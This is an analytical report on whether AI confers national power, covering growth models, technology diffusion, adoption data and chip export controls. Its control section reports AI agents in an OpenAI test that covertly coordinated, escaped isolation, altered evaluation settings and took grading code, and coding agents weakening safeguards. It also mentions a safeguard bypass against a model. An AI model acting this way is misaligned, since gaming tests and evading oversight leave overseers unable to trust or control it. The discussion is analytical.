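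Forethought's own argument relies on growth that keeps accelerating. After AGI, a country could spend its output on building more AI systems and robots, which would work to produce still more output to spend. In the essay's simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and a small initial lead widens without limit.

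Trade weakens this conclusion, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to be sure of pulling away. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Leaving the world market would still hurt, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country whose output doubled every year could recover quickly.

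Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection. Suppose American AI systems could design excellent robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn more by selling their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers. The robots, and the factories that make more robots, would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the gain. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The alliance would then dominate as a bloc, and the United States would need its partners' continued agreement.

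Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tried to find the conditions under which a lead grows or fades. His study for RAND, an American research organisation, models two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. A lead can grow even if AI never improves itself, because wide use produces data that improve the technology, and better technology attracts more use. With enough hardware, this happens when

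β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. If both leads faded by about 20% a year, the right-hand side would be 0.04, so the gap would widen if β and ρ were each above 0.2. Nobody has measured either for AGI.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these and other quantities. In about a fifth the two blocs converged, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Of these extreme outcomes, 96% involved AI that improved itself. The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. For example, a technology lead reinforces itself in the model when one number is above zero, and he drew that number evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five in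 eight simulations therefore had an intelligence explosion built in. The model does show that extreme dominance rarely appears without one, so the economic argument depends mostly on the same uncertain premise about AI research as the military argument.

### Whether rivals would wait

A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to interfere, by sabotage or even preventive attack. For China to have this reason, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, it must expect that an American monopoly on superintelligence would remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until they see clear evidence of it.

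If the follower waits until the leader is far ahead, it may be too late to slow the leader by economic means. Sytsma tested strong measures that restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research, imposed once the leader's income is five times the follower's. They prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion would therefore want to act early, when it has the least evidence that one is coming.

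### Whether the leader would control its own AI

The argument for dominance assumes that the winner's AI obeys the winner. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores the possibility of people losing control "drastically incomplete." They argue that training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why, so a system can behave well in training while pursuing something its developers never intended. Tests may not expose this, since frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system has reason to seek power even if it isn't hostile to people. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

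The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides evidence from existing models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which the agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and were less interested in stealing the answers. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case in October, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

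None of this amounts to an AI takeover, since Hugging Face contained the attack with a weaker model and the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score more than power. But the behaviour fits the pattern that Rendall and colleagues describe, in which a system breaks rules to get what its training rewarded. It also weakens the claim that AI researchers would keep secrets better than human ones, since these agents got past the barriers meant to isolate them and reached private code. A company that tried to win by handing its research to thousands of such agents would depend on the kind of supervision that failed in July, and the agents would work faster than people could check.

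Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to make its AI safe. That is possible, but with the tenfold speed-up, a laboratory with a three-month lead that stops for one month to investigate a problem loses a third of its lead, equal to ten months of progress at the old pace. Kahn reported that in September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A laboratory that believes a few months will decide who rules the world has a strong reason to refuse, unless it is confident that its rivals will slow down too.

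## Power through wide adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that most of the gain from a major technology comes once ordinary firms have learned to use it, and that it goes to the country where the most firms do so. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom instead expect power to go to whoever builds the most advanced AI first.

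Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving for decades, have uses in most industries, and lead people to invent things that make them more useful. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not drive half the machinery in American factories until about 1920. At first, owners replaced the factory's steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big savings came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the building to suit the work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, took so long because it required new buildings, new machines and many more electricians.

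### Ding's three industrial revolutions

Ding rejects the leading-sector account, in which a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industry. The country's companies invent the product, sell it to the world while they have few competitors, and use the profits to stay ahead. On this view, being first matters a great deal because the profits shrink once foreign companies catch up.

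Ding argues that no single industry is large enough to put a country ahead of its rivals. A country pulls ahead when productivity rises in hundreds of industries for decades, which gives it the wealth to pay for armies and foreign influence. This depends more on having many people with enough skill to adapt a new technology to a brewery or a railway workshop than on having a few brilliant inventors. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, training programmes and professional bodies that produce these people and agree on common standards.

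Ding's first case is Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. He attributes it to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many trades, whereas leading-sector accounts attribute it largely to cotton textiles. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adjust machines.

In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies standardized the sizes of parts such as screws.

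Ding uses Japan as a test case of a challenger that failed. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, recalls the fear in Washington in the 1980s that Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did lead in those industries, but it never overtook the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, summarises Ding's explanation that American employers used computers across the workforce and could draw on a broad pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

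The Japanese case is strong evidence against the leading-sector account. It is weaker evidence that diffusion decided the outcome, because Japan had half of America's population and its property and stock markets crashed around 1990. The United States of 1900 also had nearly twice as many people as Britain, and far more land and minerals. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of diffusion from these other possible causes.

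### Armies that invent and do not adopt

Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) similarly argues that how fast a new way of fighting spreads depends on its cost and on how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the best in the world at using battleships, it at first wanted carriers mainly for planes that could spot targets for the battleships' guns. The Japanese and American navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed naval war. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, which shows that buying the equipment was not enough.

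Horowitz sees the same resistance in the American armed forces. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was fairly easy to adopt because it threatened no powerful group's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, never went into production, and he blames bureaucratic politics. An air force led by fighter pilots has little reason to adopt pilotless aircraft quickly.

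Horowitz also explains when being first gives a lasting advantage. Stealth technology is expensive, complex and purely military, so few countries have copied it. Railways helped armies too, but merchants everywhere wanted them, so no country kept an advantage in them for long. He was writing about narrow AI, built for single tasks, and left open which pattern it would follow. Open-weight models have since made AI software more like the railway, because any army can download a capable model. If AI follows that pattern, the differences between armies will depend more on training, promotion and tactics, and the country with the best laboratories may be no better than others at changing these.

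### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular comparison of AI use, covering 147 economies. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once during the period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which starts with anonymised data from Microsoft's own products and adjusts for each country's devices and internet access.

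| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 44.6% | 48.4% | 49.9% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
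| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last column comes from البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an Emirati newspaper article on Microsoft's September update. The United States ranked 21st in both quarters of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). If the US share keeps rising by 1.7 points a quarter, it will take more than four years to reach Singapore's current level.

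South Korea's rise in AI adoption shows that a model's origin can matter little to its users. Microsoft links about five percentage points of growth there in late 2025 to a surge in ChatGPT use after OpenAI, an American company, released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models.

These figures are a poor measure of national power, though. A student who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure also leaves out AI features inside office and business software. Its coverage of parts of China is thin, so it can't show whether Americans or Chinese use AI more. Percentages also don't show how many users a country has. A third of working-age Americans is about 70 million people, whereas the Emirates have fewer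 than 10 million users.

Rankings also depend on how use is defined. Saudi Arabia came first in a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, with around two-thirds of Saudi respondents using AI every day (Zawya, *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*, 2026). Microsoft's figure for AI use across the whole Saudi working-age population is 31.4%, which puts the country 25th.

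For Ding's theory, the more important measure is how deeply firms use AI. *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025. Of the firms surveyed, 27% did not use AI, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and only 7% significantly.

### What adoption adds to output

Estimates of the economic gain vary enormously. In 2024 Acemoglu put it at no more than 0.66% over ten years for the United States. He was estimating total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His method was to take the share of work that firms could profitably give to AI within a decade, about 4.6%, and multiply it by the average cost saving on that work, about 14.4%:

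0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The gain therefore depends directly on how widely firms use AI. If they used it for half of all work and saved as much on each task as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be about 7%. He made his estimate before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own, and his figures for both adoption and savings per task are probably too low now.

Anthropic reached a much higher figure in late 2025 by extrapolating from how people used its Claude models. It estimated that the models of that time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over the next decade, which would make output per hour about 20% higher than it would otherwise be. Anthropic sells AI, and a gain that large would require far deeper use than European firms reported. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that the effects of generative AI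 had not really begun to show in American productivity. He noted that productivity growth had picked up four or five years earlier, which was before ChatGPT's release.

### Which country the theory favours

Ding argued in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy, while China concentrated on leading sectors. He told The Wire China that the United States was better than China at diffusing key technologies. In EIG's interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he said China was still a "fast follower" in AI and was not poised to overtake the United States.

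But following closely behind is only a small handicap if Ding is right about how technologies produce power. When diffusion takes twenty years, a six-month lag in models is a fortieth of that time, and a rival can make it up by training more engineers or connecting factories sooner. His theory therefore gives Americans less reason to rely on their lead in models or to worry about losing it.

Ding's theory also changes which statistics about China matter. CFR reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%, and that China receives nearly 70% of AI patents. Those figures would alarm someone who thinks national power comes from leading sectors, but Ding's theory gives more weight to how many competent engineers work in Chinese hospitals, mines and local banks. Beijing is trying to increase the use of AI in such workplaces, and has set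 national adoption targets under a plan called AI Plus. It has a strong motive, because its goal of doubling output per person between 2020 and 2035 now requires growth of nearly 4.2% a year with a shrinking workforce.

CFR argues that neither leader in frontier models will necessarily gain the most. A country that does little AI research can still adopt AI quickly if it has reliable electricity and internet access, good data, competitive firms and a supportive government. The Emirates and Singapore invested heavily in fast internet and digital training. American employers can cut jobs more easily than most, so they may save money sooner, but large layoffs could turn voters against AI and slow its spread. Europe's labour laws may delay the gains but make them less disruptive.

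This is a good argument that the countries with the leading models won't necessarily gain the most from AI. It doesn't show that they will gain less than others, and CFR itself ranks the United States and China among the world's leaders in deploying AI.

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Unlike steam engines and electricity, AI can do some of the work of improving and installing itself. An agent can write the code that connects it to a company's old databases, and can teach the staff to use the result. If AI supplies much of the skill needed to install it, the broad supply of engineers that Ding sees as America's advantage matters less, and a country with poor technical colleges could catch up quickly.

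Software development already shows how fast AI adoption can happen. In May 2025, Microsoft counted about 83,000 code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In March 2026, it counted 2.3 million, 28 times as many.

Faster diffusion could help followers benefit from each new model sooner. The first mover could still gain more if its AI speeds up its own research enough to widen its lead. The history of electricity provides little evidence about this possibility, because power companies did not use their electricity to invent the next generation of power stations.

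Defenders of the diffusion theory can reply that most organisations are much harder to change than a code repository. A ministry has to find the budget, run a tender and check security before it buys anything, and the purchase may threaten the jobs of the managers who approve it. In the European survey, firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier to wider use, followed by incompatible systems. CFR adds that some companies put off buying AI because it is changing so quickly. Data centres also need power, and the International Energy Agency forecasts that their electricity use could more than double by 2030. Americans in several states are resisting new data centres.

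Better AI would probably weaken some of these obstacles. A capable agent could help with the two that firms mention most, missing skills and incompatible systems, but it could do much less about employment law, planning permission or a shortage of electrical transformers. AI will therefore probably spread quickly in software and finance, where most of the work already happens on computers, and slowly in hospitals, construction and armies.

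If agents come to do most of the work, a country's ability to use AI will depend more on how many agents it can run than on how many of its people have tried a chatbot. Running agents takes compute, and the American lead is much larger in compute than in models. The diffusion theory would then favour the United States for a reason Ding did not give. Firms in Abu Dhabi or Seoul could still rent American compute or buy their own chips, but only while the US government allowed it.

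## Chips, models and minerals as leverage

The United States can influence who runs AI abroad because almost every advanced AI chip depends on companies that must obey American law. A chokepoint is a supply that many need and few control, so whoever can withhold it gains leverage over the rest. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) trace this leverage to networks of trade, finance and information, which tend to grow around a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who relies on it (the panopticon effect) or cut an adversary off from it (the chokepoint effect).

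A government also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the Belgian network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The United States and its allies could make SWIFT hand over information and expel Iranian banks. Washington could also get information from American internet companies, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that could order them to cut off other countries.

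Leverage also depends on the supplier's market share. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the largest share. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths.

Control of a supply therefore gives real power over another country when:

- one government, or a group of governments that agree, controls nearly all of it;
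- that government has the legal means to stop sales;
- the target cannot find a substitute before the loss hurts;
- the loss hurts the target more than it hurts the supplier.

Even then, the target may prefer the loss to doing what the supplier wants.

### The chip controls since 2022

The United States exerts its leverage through export licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods need a licence and can refuse to grant one. Its authority extends to many chips made abroad because one rule covers foreign products made with American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses both, so TSMC needs American permission to send a restricted chip from Taiwan to China.

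In October 2022 the bureau began to require licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 and links to other chips faster than 600 gigabytes per second. The bureau calculates TPP by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. It also restricted the sale of chipmaking equipment to China.

Nvidia designed new chips to fit each version of the rules.

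| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4.0 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The H800 had three times the performance of the restricted A100, but it was legal to export because its links to other chips were slower. In October 2023 the bureau closed this loophole by removing link speed as a criterion. It also extended the controls to more countries and blacklisted 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Another change that autumn required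 a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

Nvidia then made the H20, which does much less arithmetic but has very fast memory. It was poor for training but good for serving users, because inference depends heavily on memory speed. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and it often spends more time reading than calculating.

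Just before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licences and controlled the weights of some models. After protests from industry and allied governments, Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The department had blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, but Trump reversed that decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. These chips include the H200, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The H200's total processing performance is more than six times the H20's.

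The conditions in the Federal Register limit China's purchases of each chip to half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers must show that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

### Megaspeed and the rule on rented compute

The export controls had long left out remote access, so a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips, put them in a data centre and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such access, but the Senate did not pass it.

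Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business, drew attention to the gap. It supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspect that it also sent Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened an inquiry too.

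American officials began investigating these suspicions in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). But the Commerce Department did not add the company to its blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. By then Huang had briefly lost his job over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the relationship had turned the case into a scandal. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the new rule on remote access, released a week before the blacklisting, as the first policy response to the scandal. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that Commerce had not led the effort.

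The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It regulates the delivery and use of chips, which avoids the difficult question of whether renting out computing power counts as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule treats a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

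Overseas data centres have several new duties:

- They must check who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns them.
- They need a licence if they start providing significant compute to these companies after receiving the chips.
- Those that already do so must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future chip purchases.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media.

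"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, with data centres that work together counted as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, which would need eight months to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens if each ran at 400 trillion operations a second. Frontier models are much larger, so the limit should catch any serious attempt to train one in a single place. A developer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected companies, which would be enough for many experiments and for serving some users.

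The bureau also added a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. This exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence. The bureau threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

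In Farrell and Newman's terms, the rule creates a panopticon as well as a chokepoint, because data centres must now find out who uses American chips and report this in their licence applications. The rule's weakness is enforcement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the wording of Megaspeed's listing would stop foreign-made chips from reaching the company, though the bureau insisted that it would.

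### Cutting off a model

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

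The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, foreign users cut off by the order could still get most of the capability that prompted it from other models.

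On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored Fable to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

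In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It suggests that Washington can now order an American company to cut foreigners off, which Farrell and Newman thought it could not do with the internet.

The bureau's legal authority to do so is doubtful. Users abroad receive only answers to their questions, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that answering a question releases the technology behind the model. The best counterargument is that a rival can copy some of the model's abilities by collecting enough answers, a process called distillation. But under the bureau's rules, merely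 potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only at physical chokepoints, where inspectors can track goods by serial number. Anthropic switched off its models within hours of Washington's June order, faster than any customs service could cut off chips. The order was very easy to enforce on the supplier, but it gave Washington little lasting power over users, because a company that loses access to Fable can move to a competitor or download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Washington was also responding to a security problem and did not ask any foreign government for anything, so the order showed that access to models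 might be used as leverage but did not test whether that would work.

### China's minerals, magnets and batteries

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. A few of them go into the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in the motors of cars, drones, missiles and robots. China makes around 90% of these magnets, according to Evli's *Mutually assured recession*, and also dominates batteries. Goujon and colleagues think this would let Beijing "short circuit" Western production of robots and self-driving vehicles.

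China used its leverage over minerals in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, by requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Shipments to the United States collapsed, and Ford had to close its Chicago plant temporarily in May. The two governments then made a deal in which China eased its restrictions and the United States let companies such as Synopsys and Cadence resume selling chip-design software to China. American officials acknowledged making concessions on semiconductor controls in return for the minerals, according to an essay on Eric Vandenbroeck's website.

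In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They covered some foreign products containing only small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American tools. China suspended them after Trump met Xi at the end of the month.

A magnet shortage gives China leverage over American AI policy because it hurts carmakers and arms manufacturers, who then put pressure on Washington. It would do little direct damage to American data centres. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, whereas a Chinese developer that cannot buy new chips keeps using its old ones and falls behind over several years. China may therefore have the stronger leverage in a crisis that lasts a few months.

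The effect on American policy seems to have lasted. Before the Megaspeed decision, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration did not want to anger Beijing. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had delayed action on Megaspeed for the same reason.

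### Whether to sell chips to China

The Biden administration restricted chip exports because it wanted the largest possible lead in technologies that matter for security. Anthropic supports denying China chips for a similar reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in early 2025 that chip controls could decide whether China gets the millions of chips it would need to match the United States once AI becomes more capable than people. On this view, chips are the one essential input China cannot yet make enough of, so every chip sold to it reduces the American lead.

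Huang and Sacks argue that selling chips to China preserves American power better than withholding them. Chinese programmers who use Nvidia's chips write their code for Nvidia's software, which makes switching expensive. If Nvidia leaves the Chinese market, Huawei gets those customers and the revenue to improve its own chips, which it can later sell worldwide. Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

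Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that no large technology company dared to propose selling China leading AI hardware when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025, but that executives were openly arguing for exports by September. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to Lutnick that the H20 decision was "a strategic misstep". Nvidia would profit from the sales, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

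The case for selling Nvidia's chips to China depends on Beijing letting its companies stay dependent on them, which Beijing has so far resisted. Lutnick's remark offended Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips altogether. A government that sees dependence as a danger will also keep paying for Huawei's development whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell.

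Selling American chips to China also takes little business from Huawei while Huawei's production is limited and it can sell every chip it makes. The American chips would mostly add to China's total. Once Huawei can supply the whole market, Nvidia's sales would start to replace Huawei's, but by then Chinese developers would have a substitute and the United States would have lost much of its leverage.

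Denying Chinese developers compute makes sense only if a shortage would hold them back. Goujon and colleagues report that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named limited compute as a main obstacle to competing with American companies. These statements could be excuses or requests for help from Beijing, but DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors the same thing, and he had little reason to make his company's prospects sound worse than they were.

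China could be short of compute even though many of its new data centres stood partly idle in 2025. The spare capacity was probably hard to use for training frontier models, because it consisted of weaker chips spread over many small sites with different owners.

The controls account for only part of the gap in compute. Four American companies planned to spend $320 billion on infrastructure in 2025, while forecasts put all of China's AI spending at $98 billion. The United States would probably have a large lead even without controls, though Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want.

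Export controls on chips can slow a country down even if they have gaps. Phenomenal World argues that either DeepSeek built R1 without restricted American chips, so the controls don't prevent innovation, or it obtained them illegally, so the controls don't work. DeepSeek said it had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. A congressional committee concluded that the company had also bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Even if both accounts are true, they show only that the early rules had gaps.

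Chinese developers have three main ways to get around the controls:

- **Smuggling.** Besides the servers that seem to have reached China through Malaysia, Chinese universities on the American blacklist have obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described by Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. This can supply a laboratory, but probably not a national industry.
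- **Renting.** Foreign data centres may provide far more than smugglers do, because until November the business was largely in the open. The new rule will make it harder, if the bureau enforces it.
- **Distillation.** This saves compute, and chip controls do nothing to stop it. It works best for catching up, since the copied model must already exist, and it doesn't provide the chips needed to serve millions of users.

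Goujon and colleagues call all three partial solutions that Washington could still restrict further. Congress may soon do so through the annual defence bill, which is likely to include measures, supported by OpenAI, that would track chips after export, let Congress review licences and press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

China's domestic production is the most important workaround in the long run, because Washington cannot shut it down. But it depends heavily on foreign chipmaking equipment, so a government that wants to preserve the American lead should probably care more about equipment than about a few shipments of H20 chips.

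Overall, the evidence suggests that denying China chips limits its compute, and gives little support to the idea that selling them would keep China dependent. The controls have done less to hold back China's models, the best of which are still only months behind after four years. If a lead of that size brings little power, the controls may not be worth the lost revenue and retaliation.

### Whether leverage weakens with use

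Farrell and Newman warned in 2019 about the "potential overuse" of these tools. Each cut-off shows other countries what they depend on and gives them a reason to replace it. After China stopped shipping magnets, the US Defense Department bought a large stake in the company that runs the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and agreed to buy its output for ten years. The June order gave companies and governments abroad a new reason to prefer open-weight models.

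But leverage doesn't always weaken with repeated use. The United States has used the dollar against its adversaries for more than two decades, and Fishman notes that it still features in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions. Many governments want an alternative, but each would have to persuade everyone it trades with to switch too. How long leverage lasts seems to depend mostly on how hard the supply is to replace. A substitute for a model may be available to download. A mine and refinery take years to build, but the chemistry is well understood. The most advanced chipmaking machines are even harder to replace, because a rival would have to reproduce the work of hundreds of specialised suppliers.

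A country also loses leverage over time if it holds back from using it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rule, because it already considered its dependence on foreign chips dangerous. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency without them. Delaying the controls would have given China more years of access to the best foreign chips and machines while it developed its own.

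Using leverage can also make later threats more credible. Before 2025, Washington could doubt that Beijing would stop mineral exports, given the lost sales and damage to its reputation. It now knows that Beijing will, and American officials took this into account when they decided which Chinese companies to blacklist. Until the new mines and refineries are ready, the threat alone may influence American policy.

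## When competition becomes a race

People who talk about an AI race may mean commercial competition, a technology race or an arms race. In commercial competition, companies sell rival products and nobody wins for good. OpenAI and Anthropic can both make money, and the company with the worse model this month can release the better one next month. A technology race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first gets something the others can no longer have. In an arms race, states build up military strength in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. An arms race doesn't need a finish line, since each side only wants to be stronger than the other.

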